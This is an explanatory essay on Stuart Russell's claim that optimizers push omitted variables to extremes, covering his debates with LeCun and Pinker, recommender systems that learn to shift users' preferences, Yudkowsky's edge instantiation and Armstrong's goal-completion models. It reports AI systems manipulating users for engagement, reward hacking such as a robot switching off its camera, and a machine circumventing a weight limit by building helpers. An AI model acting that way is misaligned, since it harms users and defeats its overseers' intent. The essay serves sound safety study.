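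LeCun's main answer was that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a machine without safeguard terms in its objective. A car without brakes would kill people, he said, but nobody would leave out the brakes. This bears on omitted variables because each safeguard adds one to the objective. But designers may never add enough of them, and a safeguard for one variable can make the outcome worse for another.

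Suppose the reservoir supplies a wetland as well as the farm and the river. The farm can use only 6 of the 10 units, so the wetland might receive anything from 0 to 4. To protect the river, a careful designer adds a rule that it must always get at least 4 units. The farm takes 6 and the river gets the other 4, so the wetland dries out, though it might have survived without the rule.

LeCun would presumably reply that someone should then add a term for the wetland. He argued for objectives that people can update quickly when problems appear, and compared this to the way societies use laws to correct the behaviour of companies. The first of several points on which he hoped everyone could agree was that "not all consequences of a fixed set of incentives can be predicted". In saying so, he concedes most of what Russell needs about omission. He disagreed with Russell about whether people would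 notice the damage and correct it in time.

Correction works when the damage is visible and reversible and the machine doesn't resist being changed. Yoshua Bengio, another deep learning pioneer, was moderating the discussion. He worried that more powerful agents make each mistake more harmful and leave less time to react. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, and that Russell was not because of the stakes. This seems right about LeCun and Russell, who disagreed more about how much risk is acceptable than about what objectives leave out.

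LeCun also observed that engineers train AI systems in advance, and that the systems then carry out their tasks without regard to the objective. He thought they therefore could not depart from their original behaviour. But training is optimization, so it could push an omitted variable to an extreme before anyone used the system.

Russell came closest to his 2014 claim in a remark about *externalities*, the economic term for costs that fall on people outside a transaction, such as pollution. He described them as "the things not stated in the given objective function that get damaged" when a system optimizes that function. He noted that a government can measure pollution fairly easily and tax it, which brings it into a company's objective. Effects on what people believe and want are much harder to measure, so he recommended machines that don't interfere with things whose value is unclear.

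*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, a later commentary, complained that "confusion hangs thick in the air" throughout the discussion. It argued that the participants should have been asking how likely seeking power is to be the best strategy. This is a fair criticism of the dispute over the coffee robot, but it has less bearing on safeguard terms and externalities, where the question is what happens to the things an objective leaves out.

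Russell's later account of the exchange was unfair to LeCun on one point. Facebook had dropped an objective based on clicks some years before, and Russell took this as proof that competent people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. He told Pinker that LeCun had said Facebook dropped it "because it was the incorrect objective". In the thread, LeCun said only that the company had stopped using it, and Russell supplied the reason. LeCun considered the change a routine example of the kind of correction he was recommending.

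### The argument with Pinker

Pinker's objection was similar to LeCun's but went further. He mentioned stories in which an AI system floods a town because its only goal is to regulate the water behind a dam, or gives people tumours because its only goal is to cure cancer, and called them "self-refuting". He said that no engineer designs even a simple product around a single goal. A car, for example, has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. He also argued that a machine that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would not be intelligent.

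Russell correctly replied that the number of goals was irrelevant, because a machine with several goals must weigh them against one another to make decisions, which produces a single ranking of possible futures. In the terms of his 2014 sentence, Pinker was attacking the case where k is 1, but the claim applies to any k smaller than n. For example, the dam could have separate goals for water level, electricity and fish and still flood the town.

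Pinker's point still has some merit. Adding to an objective will also protect some of the things it still leaves out, because they are linked to things it includes. A dam operator whose objective includes the cost of repairing roads has a reason not to flood the town, even if the objective doesn't include the welfare of the people who live there. Russell's argument establishes that even a detailed objective will have gaps, but not that they are as dangerous as the gaps in a simpler one.

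The catalytic converter is an awkward example for Pinker. Manufacturers began fitting it widely only after cars had polluted cities for decades, and largely because regulators required it. Clean air was an omitted variable that people added to the objective after the harm was plain. The example supports LeCun's view that we correct objectives as we go along, but not the view that competent designers include everything important from the start.

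Pinker's claim about intelligence is less convincing. Earlier in the conversation he had endorsed David Hume's view that reason can't choose our ultimate goals, and had said that the ability to achieve a goal is distinct from the goal itself. If so, a machine could be extremely good at achieving a goal that leaves out most of what we value. Russell complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean "behaves as we would wish", which rules out the problem by definition.

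Brooks had made a subtler version of the same objection, that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell agreed that the machine may well be aware of the problems, but replied that this would change its behavior only if they counted against its objective, which by assumption they don't. This reply addresses omitted variables. When he answered another of Pinker's arguments, that dangerous AI would need something like an alpha male's ambition, he returned instead to self-preservation and resources.

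Pinker also thought engineers would test any system thoroughly before giving it control over anything important. Russell disagreed, pointing out that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a fault that caused some arithmetic errors. Testing for omitted variables is harder still, because the testers have to know what to look at. The reservoir program would pass a test that measured only the farm's water, even if the river ran dry.

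In the same conversation, Russell said he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, because we would probably get early warnings and either solve the problem or restrict further development. His "almost inevitable" of 2022 referred to what would happen if researchers kept to the standard model. Both statements are consistent with why he raised the subject: he thought engineers can't prevent a failure that nobody is willing to discuss.

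Near the end, Russell borrowed an example from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who had compared fossil fuel companies to machines maximizing a badly designed objective, profit, which left out the climate. Pinker preferred what he called a simpler explanation: people want energy, fossil fuels are the easiest way to get it, and "no one has had to pay for the external damage they do". On this example, at least, Pinker had given Russell's explanation in different words. Damage that nobody has to pay for is an externality, and Russell had defined externalities the year before as the damage done to things outside the objective.

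## Russell's example of recommender systems

Russell's usual real-world example of a harmful omission is the *recommender system*, the software that chooses which posts, articles or videos each user of a website sees. Companies generally train these systems to maximize engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. This objective leaves out what users believe and how well their lives are going. Russell claims that the systems have learned to make people's political views more extreme because this produces more clicks.

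If Russell is right, an optimizer has already pushed an omitted variable in a harmful direction for a very large number of people, whereas the dam and coffee robot examples are only thought experiments. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021) quotes a passage of *Human Compatible* in which he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

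### How a system could learn to change its users

The obvious way to get clicks is to show people what they already like. Russell wrote that the real solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He explained this more fully to Pomeroy, in *The promises and perils of AI*, a World Economic Forum podcast from January 2022. To the algorithm, he said, each person is "simply a click history", a record of what it showed them and whether they clicked. His argument has four steps:

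1. The system learns from users' responses which choices produce the most clicks in the long run.
2. Its choices also change the users. Each item has a small effect, but people see hundreds a day.
3. A more predictable user clicks more often, because the system can more reliably find something they will click on.
4. People with more extreme political views are more predictable.

Training would then favour a system that makes people's views more extreme, although nobody intended this and the system has no concept of politics.

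An invented example shows why the long run matters. Suppose a moderate user clicks on 40 per cent of the items that suit them best, and a partisan clicks on 60 per cent. Turning the moderate into a partisan takes 20 items of propaganda, and the moderate clicks on only 30 per cent of those. Over 1,000 items, a system that keeps the user moderate gets 400 clicks, and one that converts them first gets 594. But a system trained only to get the next click would never start converting them, because the moderate is less likely to click on the first piece of propaganda than on an item that suits them.

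In this example the objective is the number of clicks, and the omitted variable is the user's political opinion. The two are causally linked, unlike in Russell's example of the orange sky, because the user's opinion affects how often they click later. The system can change opinions without representing them, just as the reservoir program could drain a river that it had no variable for.

The four steps are not equally well supported. It is uncontroversial that recommenders learn from clicks. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, write in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that companies have increasingly trained recommenders for long-term engagement. They also cite experiments in which changing what people see affected their moods, beliefs and preferences.

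Making users more predictable can plausibly increase clicks, but only if they reliably click on something the system can supply. A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and worth nothing to the company.

The claim about political extremes is weaker. In the book, Russell writes that people with more extreme views "tend to be" more predictable. In his 2021 Reith Lecture, quoted in New Statesman (2021), he said they "seemed to be". In an aside in the book, reproduced in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*, he considered whether some articles might appeal just as reliably to die-hard centrists, but found it hard to imagine what they would be. Yet he gave Pomeroy the example of a system learning that someone prefers cricket scores to celebrity news. A person who opens every cricket score is surely as predictable as any partisan, and might have no strong political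 views.

The claim that real systems have learned to do all this is a further conjecture. Russell told Pomeroy that they had, "at least according to the mathematical models that we built". He said the companies don't disclose the relevant facts, and that analyses of the available data were suggestive but "not conclusive". These remarks are much more cautious than the passage about fascism and NATO, and they seem to reflect what he knew more accurately.

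### Political and mathematical extremes

An extreme political view is far from the centre of opinion, whereas an extreme value in mathematics is at or near the end of a variable's range. The two coincide here only if users become more profitable the further their views are from the centre, all the way to the end of the spectrum.

That may not be so, because someone radical enough to leave YouTube for a smaller site no longer clicks on anything on YouTube. The most profitable user might be a committed partisan who is still some way from the end of the range, much as the field in the earlier example gave its best harvest at 5 units of water. And if both ends of the spectrum made people more predictable, the system might push left-wing users left and right-wing users right, which could split the population without changing the average opinion.

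The 80,000 Hours podcast's summary of the book describes algorithms convincing users of "strong and distinctive political opinions, whatever those might be". This version of the mechanism requires only that users become easier to satisfy. They need not become politically extreme, since a person can hold a centrist opinion strongly.

### A recommender trained on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the mechanism on simulated users. Each user's preferences give every item a value, and the user is more likely to choose items with higher values. The user's preferences then shift toward ones the user expects to be more convenient, given what the recommender has been showing. The simulation represents preferences as angles, and users start at around 130 degrees. Users with preferences near 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

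The researchers trained one recommender, which they call *myopic*, to maximize immediate engagement, and another to maximize engagement over the long run. The long-run system scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for the myopic one. The long-run system also shifted users' preferences far from where they started and gathered them in one region. The myopic system had a similar but much smaller effect.

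Carroll and colleagues also calculated how much users would have valued the same items if they had kept their original preferences. The result was 1.99 for the myopic system and −0.08 for the long-run one. The long-run system, which had the highest engagement, was therefore giving people things they would originally have considered worthless.

This supports Russell's claim that an optimizer will change an omitted variable when doing so improves its score. It can't support the claim that political extremists are more predictable, because the researchers decided in advance which users would be predictable. They also acknowledged choosing a set-up in which a long-run system would act on its incentive to manipulate people. They wrote that the extent to which this happens in practice "has yet to be measured". Because users' preferences were represented as angles on a circle, which has no ends,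 their final preferences were extreme only in how predictable they made the users.

Carroll and colleagues then tried the kind of remedy LeCun had recommended, adding terms to the objective. The new terms rewarded the long-run system for items that users would have valued with their original preferences, or with the preferences they would have developed under a random recommender. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, while value measured by users' original preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30 per cent, which a company that earns its money from engagement might well consider large.

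### A simpler explanation

zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would learn to change people's preferences, but doubted that current ones did. Changing people is hard, and any gain from making them more predictable would probably be lost in the noise, or be tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they already want to click on.

In the same discussion, a commenter called reallyeli proposed the simpler explanation that people click on extreme political content, so a system trained on clicks shows it to them. The content may make them more extreme, but this is a side effect, and the system would have shown it to them anyway. Suppose the moderate user in the invented example clicks on 50 per cent of the propaganda instead of 30. Even a myopic system would then show propaganda from the start, which would also convert the user.

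If extreme content simply gets more clicks, society might be no better off than if the harm came from the system's long-term planning. Opinions would still be tied to the objective, since protecting them would mean giving up clicks. But a company could prevent harm from long-term planning by training the system only on immediate responses, which would not help if extreme content simply gets more clicks.

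Two studies fit the simpler explanation. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combined simulations with experiments on hundreds of people, using rankings that responded to users' activity. As its title indicates, rewarding engagement was enough to amplify extremism. A popularity-based ranking can have this effect without planning how to change anyone.

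The other concerns X, formerly Twitter. Stanford (2026) reported that the "For You" feed showed people more posts that clashed with their professed values than posts that matched them. The researchers pointed to ranking by engagement, because people engage more with content they disagree with. This is a good real-world case of an omitted variable coupled to an objective, but it doesn't fit Russell's mechanism well, because bringing users round to the views they are shown would do little to increase engagement that comes from disagreement.

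reallyeli also suggested a way to distinguish the two explanations. Offer the system a choice between an item that is very likely to get a click and one that is less likely to, but that polarizes the people who do click on it. A system that chose the second item would be giving up clicks now in order to change its users. The main studies of YouTube have asked other questions.

### What YouTube recommends

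Much of the early evidence about YouTube was anecdotal. In January 2020 Quanta Magazine reported that after a researcher watched footage of Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube offered her white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She also found that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. The same month, Slate Star Codex's review of *Human Compatible* objected that recent studies had found YouTube's algorithms did not tend to radicalize viewers and might even do the reverse, though it added that older versions of the algorithms might have been worse.

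YouTube substantially changed its recommendations in 2019, the year Russell's book came out, so later studies of the new system can't be used to determine whether he was right about the old one.

In the most careful of these studies, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the system's influence from the user's own choices. They began with the browsing records of 87,988 people in the United States between October 2021 and December 2022. They selected 125 viewing histories, of which 32 were almost entirely centrist and 93 were mostly far-right. They deliberately over-represented far-right histories, which made up only about 1 per cent of the full sample.

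For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one always picked at random from the sidebar, and one always picked at random from the homepage.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations played less partisan videos than the real person had chosen. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. The videos also did not become more extreme as the accounts played more of them. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but remained longer on the homepage.

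Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and that recommendations play "if anything, a moderating role". This is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube leads viewers to extremist videos if they keep accepting its suggestions. It is weaker evidence against Russell, because the automated accounts that the study compared with real viewers have no opinions to change. If years of recommendations had already made a real viewer more partisan, Hosseinmardi and colleagues would have counted that partisanship as the viewer's own preference.

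Still, YouTube offered heavy far-right viewers more moderate videos than they would have chosen, which Russell's mechanism would not lead one to expect. A system that made people partisan to get reliable clicks from them should then show them partisan videos, because those are the videos that would get the clicks.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) reached a less reassuring result in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, which used 100,000 automated accounts. They found no meaningful increase in how ideologically extreme the recommendations were as the accounts followed them further, but a growing share came from channels that were extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic, especially for right-leaning accounts. A conspiracy video needn't be further to the left or right than the video before it, so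 a measure of ideology alone would miss this kind of harm.

### Whether recommendations change opinions

Studies with automated accounts measure exposure, but researchers need human viewers to find out whether exposure changes anyone's mind. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants on a site that resembled YouTube.

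In three of the experiments, people began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. Some participants saw evenly balanced recommendations, while others saw three out of four that took the same side as the video they had just watched. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so.

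The recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed on the site, but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. The choice of the first video did affect ideological moderates, so the videos were capable of influencing some people.

Liu and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out effects from long-term exposure or on small, vulnerable groups. Russell's argument depends on long exposure. He told Pomeroy that hundreds of small nudges a day, for days on end, can move someone a long way. If each video moved a person by a thousandth of a point on a ten-point scale, five videos would have no visible effect. Five thousand would move them by half the scale if the effects added up and nothing else in the person's life counteracted them, but neither condition is guaranteed.

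Such tiny effects would also be hard for a recommender to learn from, which was part of zdgroff's original doubt. But the platforms have far more data than any experiment. Russell put the figure at trillions of interactions a week, so a company's system might respond to a pattern too small to detect among 8,883 volunteers.

Opinions on policy may also be the wrong thing to measure. An experiment on X during the 2024 United States election did find a short-term effect on *affective polarization*, people's hostility toward the other political side. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain suggested that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity in it has a measurable effect. The expert also cautioned that the experiment ran during the most heated stage of the campaign, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

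A direct test of Russell's mechanism would randomly assign some users to a recommender trained on the next click and others to one trained on clicks over many months. It would then compare the two groups' opinions and how predictable they had become. zdgroff considered a smaller study that would check whether people who use a recommender become more predictable than people who don't. zdgroff thought this study might well find nothing, and that such a result would be informative only if the researchers had access to one of the algorithms Russell was talking about and as much data as it normally has. Russell told Pomeroy that even Facebook's oversight board could not see the company's internal data.

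## How the sentence was quoted

Russell's sentence about variables accounts for 49 of the roughly 650 words in his Edge comment. It makes sense on its own, and readers soon quoted it without the rest. Most of them assumed it was true. Two texts from 2016 paraphrased the idea and did more to explain why it might be true.

### Readers and reference pages

A member of an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* quoted the sentence early on, calling it a concise mathematical description of what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. The reader noticed that Russell seemed to think such behaviour likely, and asked whether anyone knew more about it happening in practice.

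That was the right question, but the sentence doesn't answer it. It uses mathematical terms without specifying which functions and constraints it covers, as a mathematical result would. Linear programming offered a partial answer, since many variables in such problems do end up at the limits of their ranges. But engineers can look at the solution and add a constraint if they dislike it, so evidence that optimizers reach extremes isn't by itself evidence of harm.

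In 2017 AI Impacts published a page on Russell's argument that reproduces the sentence, the fables and both of his numbered reasons for concern. AI Impacts adds only a short summary, saying that advanced AI poses a risk because it will be able to make high-quality decisions but may not share human values perfectly. The summary covers Russell's first reason but not his second, about resources, and it restricts the argument to advanced AI, which Russell's sentence does not.

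The page omits Russell's remark that he was offering a convincing argument, not a proof, and that he only needed to show a possibility "more than infinitesimal". Readers of the page could easily take the passage for an established result.

Shorter quotations leave out more of Russell's argument. An online collection of quotations includes his sentence and the line about the genie, but neither numbered reason. In 2022 someone entered the sentence in a contest for short arguments about AI safety, adding only Russell's name. A newcomer who read that entry would have to work out what an unconstrained variable is and why a machine would push one to an extreme value. Much of the entry's persuasive force must have come from Russell's reputation and the textbook tone.

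The idea also circulates in looser words. As of autumn 2026, a popular online encyclopedia's article on existential risk from AI says that researchers can write a utility function for minimizing delay in a telecommunications network, but not one for human flourishing. It adds that a function expressing only some values will tend to trample the values it leaves out. This is stronger than what Russell wrote, because it makes harm the usual result rather than a possibility.

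The difference matters in the network example. An optimizer that minimizes delay has no reason to change the colour of the cables, but it might well remove encryption, because encrypting messages takes time. Whether it sacrifices a value depends on whether protecting that value adds delay.

### Incomplete objectives in legal scholarship

Some legal scholars start from the same worry about incomplete objectives. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, argues that the function that scores an AI system's actions during training inevitably captures human values incompletely, and that training covers only a small part of the situations the system might later face. He concludes that AI will "often choose actions unaligned with our preferred paths".

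Russell's claim concerns only the first of these gaps. A system with a complete objective could still fail in an unfamiliar situation because its training never covered anything similar, even if no optimizer had pushed any variable to an extreme.

Nay compares the problem to writing a contract, where the parties can't foresee every situation. The law deals with this by supplementing specific rules with *standards*, general requirements that people can apply to new cases. His main example is fiduciary duty, the obligation of someone such as a trustee to act in another person's interest. He wants AI systems to learn from law how to interpret instructions in this way.

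Suppose a contractor agrees to supply the reservoir's farm with as much water as possible, and the contract doesn't mention the river. If he reads it literally, he may drain the river, whereas a contractor with a general duty of care would leave some water in it. This illustrates well what goes wrong when a machine takes its instructions too literally. But the contractor drains the river because more water for the farm means more pay, and his literal reading explains only why the contract doesn't stop him. If the farm could use only half the water, he might read the contract just as literally and do no damage.

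For some legal purposes, it hardly matters how often optimizers push omitted variables to extremes. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventing possible serious harm. They accept that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is and agree only that the risk isn't zero.

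Russell set a similarly low threshold in 2014. His sentence surely meets it, but so would much weaker arguments. A reader can think states should take precautions and still doubt that the sentence is true of most optimizers.

### Edge instantiation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, quoted the sentence and built on it in *Edge instantiation* (2016). He hypothesized that for most objectives people might give an advanced AI, the best-scoring outcome will lie at an edge of the range of possible solutions and will look to us like a "weird extreme". He presented this as a special case of Bostrom's perverse instantiation.

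His main example comes from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving AI systems the goal of making people smile. A system could learn this goal from pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky had replied that such a system would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces, because these would count as smiles and it could make far more of them than real smiles.

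This example gives the reason missing from Russell's comment. Suppose the system has 1,000 grams of material. It can make 10 faces weighing 100 grams each, or 1,000 faces weighing 1 gram each. The objective counts faces but leaves out their size. Because the material is limited, smaller faces allow more of them, so the system makes them as small as it can. Russell gave this sort of reason four years later, in his conversation with Pinker.

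Yudkowsky also distinguished extremes from ambiguity. "Smile" is an ambiguous word, and a machine that picked at random from everything the word covers might surprise us, but it would pick some large faces and some small ones. A machine that maximizes the number of faces will pick the smallest every time, so the problem is systematic and we can predict its direction.

He generalized too far from this. He wrote that Russell had observed that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to set "all unconstrained aspects" to extreme values, but Russell had written "often" and had not used the word "all". The smiley faces are a counterexample. The same number would fit whether they all faced north or east, so the objective gives the system no reason to prefer either direction.

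Yudkowsky's other examples vary in the same way. He wrote that a universe with the maximum number of paperclips contains no humans, which follows if the atoms in human bodies could be made into paperclips. He also wrote that optimizing for human safety would drive human freedom to zero. This is less clear, because people locked in padded rooms get ill from lack of exercise, so the safest amount of freedom might be small but not zero.

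Much of Yudkowsky's essay explains why obvious repairs fail. He imagines telling a machine to fill a cauldron, expecting it to use four buckets of water, and finding that it has flooded the workplace. If the objective rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets are better than four. If someone forbids the machine to move more than 50 kilograms, it can use its 50 kilograms to build other machines that move the rest. If the objective is 1 when the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, the machine can still keep pouring to raise the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

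Another fix is to build a machine that accepts any plan with at least a 99.9 per cent chance of success. This test doesn't favour flooding the workplace, but it doesn't rule it out either, so the choice may depend on some minor part of the program. In Yudkowsky's example, the component that suggests plans also tries to save disk space, and "keep pouring" may take less space to store than "pour four buckets, then shut down".

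This is a case of indifference. When the objective doesn't depend on a variable, correcting its extreme value doesn't make the objective any worse, but someone still has to correct it before the water rises.

Yudkowsky thought that testing would give false reassurance. A weak system that learned to value smiles might only be able to produce them by making people happy, and its designers would see everything going well. The molecular faces would become an option only after the system grew more capable. He therefore believed that developers needed at least one of three things, none of which MIRI knew how to build:

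- an objective that covers everything people care about, so that no omitted variable matters
- a system that optimizes only to a limited degree, at every stage of its reasoning
- a system that avoids large effects on anything people might consider important.

### Side effects

A few months later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described a similar problem in the language of machine learning. The researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, deliberately avoided scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought led to imprecise speculation. One of their five problems was negative *side effects*, the damage a system does to its surroundings while carrying out its task.

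"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. If its reward depends only on the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its path. The paper says that an objective focused on one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" over the others, so the system might cause major disruption if doing so gives it "even a tiny advantage" in its task.

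Amodei and colleagues use "indifference" to mean that the objective assigns no value to the vase, so the vase is an omitted variable. Unlike the lamp with its own power supply, the vase affects how well the system can do, because going around it takes longer. They thus state the condition that Russell left out, that the disruption must help with the task, and under that condition a vase in another room would be safe.

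"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" makes a weaker claim than Russell or Yudkowsky does. It describes disruption rather than extreme values, and a broken vase needn't be at the end of any range. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't predict that harder optimization will keep moving an omitted variable in the same direction until it can go no further.

In the sentence, Russell said that the results may be bad if people care about an omitted variable, but he didn't explain why they would be. Amodei and colleagues suggested that side effects are harmful on average because they disturb a state that may already reflect what people want. Russell later made the same argument about a robot fetching coffee.

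They treated side effects separately from *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well by defeating the purpose of its objective. A cleaning robot that breaks a vase to save time has caused a side effect, while one that switches off its camera to avoid seeing any mess has hacked its reward. By this division, the member of the reading group had put Russell's sentence in the wrong category, because perverse instantiation is closer to reward hacking and a sentence about neglected variables is closer to side effects. The categories overlap, however, since Yudkowsky's smiley faces defeat the purpose of the objective through a variable it omits.

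One remedy they considered was a penalty for changing the environment, which might protect all the omitted variables without anyone having to list them. But even a penalty that covers the right variable can leave it at an extreme. In the reservoir example, suppose the river starts with all 10 units of water and the program scores 1 for each unit it sends to the farm. With a penalty of 0.9 per unit taken, the program still gains 0.1 per unit and takes all 10. With a penalty of 1.1, it takes none. If the penalty is instead 0.1 times the square of the amount taken, the best choice is 5 units, so the shape of the penalty matters as well as its size.

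Amodei and colleagues were more concerned with how to define change. A robot that must keep the world as it first found it will resist changes made by other people. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing seems better, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Penalizing the robot for its potential influence could even lead it to destroy a vase to remove its own option of breaking the vase later.

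### Whether these versions came from Russell

In his essay, Yudkowsky twice credits Russell with the general observation about unconstrained variables, but he had replied to Hibbard years before Russell's Edge comment. Russell seems to have given him a general way to describe something he already believed.

The passage about indifference in *Concrete Problems* probably arose separately from Russell's sentence. The paper's authors certainly knew of Russell's work, since one of them, Paul Christiano, was at Berkeley, and the paper discusses an early form of the assistance game as a possible way to avoid side effects. But it doesn't credit Russell with the passage. For an earlier version, it cites a 2012 post on machines designed to have a low impact by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

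*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, repeats the point about indifference and credits it to *Concrete Problems*. One environment is based on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. The system's reward depends only on reaching a goal, with no penalty for leaving a box stuck. This gave researchers something they could test, which Russell's sentence alone did not.

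*Be Considerate* (2021) combines the two lines by quoting the passage about indifference and then citing Russell's 2019 example of a robot that is sent to buy coffee and kills people in the shop. In this example, the people's survival is coupled to the robot's goal because they stand between it and the coffee.

Armstrong, whose post came two years before Russell's comment, later quoted Russell's sentence in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*. Unlike most who had repeated it, he questioned it, writing, "It is not immediately obvious that this is true."

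## Stuart Armstrong's two uses of the claim

On 13 January 2016, Armstrong published a post on extending an AI's stated objectives, according to *New(ish) AI control ideas*, the index he kept of his own proposals. The post opened with Russell's sentence and accepted it as true. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, published on 8 June 2021, opens with the same sentence but then questions it.

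### The drive to the airport

In the 2016 post, Armstrong imagines an AI that directs a car and is told to get someone to the airport as fast as possible. The instructions leave out any maximum speed or acceleration, the traffic rules, and the survival of the passengers and everyone else on the road. Armstrong calls a short journey the *stated objective*, and the things people want but didn't mention *unstated objectives*. An unstated objective is an omitted variable that people care about. He calls variables that nobody cares about for their own sake *free variables*. Russell's word "unconstrained" covers both unstated objectives and free variables.

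Armstrong thought people leave objectives unstated because the objectives are complicated or don't come to mind. For example, nobody asks a taxi driver to arrive with the passenger alive. This is usually harmless. Some unstated objectives correlate with stated ones, as being healthy normally correlates with having a heartbeat. Others hardly vary. If no driver in the AI's training examples killed a passenger, leaving out the passengers' survival made no difference in those examples.

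But these facts describe ordinary circumstances, and strong optimization can lead to unusual ones. A machine told only to keep a heart beating could attach it to a pump. A car that considers accelerations no human driver has tried may find some that save time but would kill any passenger. Armstrong concluded that optimizing the stated objectives will "typically" set other variables to extreme values, and that this becomes more likely as the optimization gets stronger and the surroundings less familiar.

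This adds to the idea of coupling by explaining why designers might not foresee the problem. In ordinary traffic a crash makes the passenger late, so minimizing delay also favors safe driving. Minimizing delay endangers the passenger only outside the range of conditions the designers have seen. Armstrong's "typically" is still too strong for variables with no link to the objective. Signalling before a turn takes no time, so minimizing delay gives no reason to stop signalling.

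One response is to keep the AI's surroundings ordinary, so that the old correlations continue to hold. Armstrong worked on this with Levinstein in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), where they tried to define low impact in general terms, so that a powerful AI would not change the world much even if its goal were dangerous. But in his 2016 post, Armstrong had called such methods somewhat indirect. He wanted an AI that could work out the unstated objectives and act on them.

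Armstrong used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. In his version, the reward for an action is a weighted sum of features of the situation, and the algorithm estimates the weights. He proposed using the stated objectives to restrict the possible weights and having the AI learn the rest by watching human drivers.

### The rocket and its passenger

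A week later, *Goal completion* named the method and introduced a small model to try it on. A rocket has to carry a passenger along a line of squares and stop at a space station. Each turn, it can change its velocity by up to 3 squares per turn in either direction. The stated objective is speed, with a penalty of 1 per turn. The true objective adds a penalty of 10 for each change of 2, which the passenger finds uncomfortable, and 1,000 if the passenger dies, which any change of 3 causes.

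If the station is 36 squares away, a rocket that uses only changes of 1 needs 12 turns. Changes of 2 reduce this to 9, and changes of 3 to 7. A program given only the stated objective will therefore choose the seven-turn trip, which kills the passenger, to save five turns. Under the true objective, the gentle trip has a penalty of 12 and the fatal one 1,007. Human pilots always make the gentle trip, and the AI can learn from their trips.

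The model also includes a pair of dice on the windscreen, which fly off if the rocket overshoots the station. In every human trip the passenger lives and the dice stay on, but only the passenger matters. Armstrong told a reader that he expected the AI to work this out from the pilots' choices. Changes of 3 would best serve the stated goal, but no pilot uses them and the AI knows that they kill the passenger, so it can infer that there is probably a penalty for killing the passenger. It has no such evidence about the dice, because overshooting the station doesn't save time.

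Another reader described the difference using *shadow prices*. The shadow price of a limit is how much the objective could improve if the limit were relaxed by one unit. Keeping the passenger alive has a positive shadow price, measured in turns, while the shadow price of keeping the dice on is zero. This is the difference between coupling and indifference, and it favours Armstrong's remedy. A rocket optimized for speed would sacrifice the omitted variables that careful pilots give up time to protect, so the pilots' behaviour is informative about the variables in danger. That holds only while the new task resembles the old one. If overshooting some other station did save time, the AI could not infer from the pilots' behaviour whether anyone minded losing the dice.

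The AI learns less from the pilots' behaviour about how much things matter. In a second *Goal completion* post, from 25 January, Armstrong pointed out that the AI can't learn how changes of 2 compare with changes of 3, because the pilots use neither. It would avoid both, but in an emergency it couldn't tell the uncomfortable option from the deadly one. He suggested also showing it extreme cases, such as a rocket rushing to deliver medical supplies.

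He then considered an AI whose model has no feature for discomfort. With changes of 3 ruled out, it calculates that 9 turns is best but observes the pilots taking 12. No weights on the features in its model make the pilots' trip the best one, so it has to guess a new feature, and it could ask people whether the guess is right. If it could invent any feature, it could fit the pilots' trips perfectly and still go badly wrong elsewhere, so Armstrong wanted a short list of plausible candidates.

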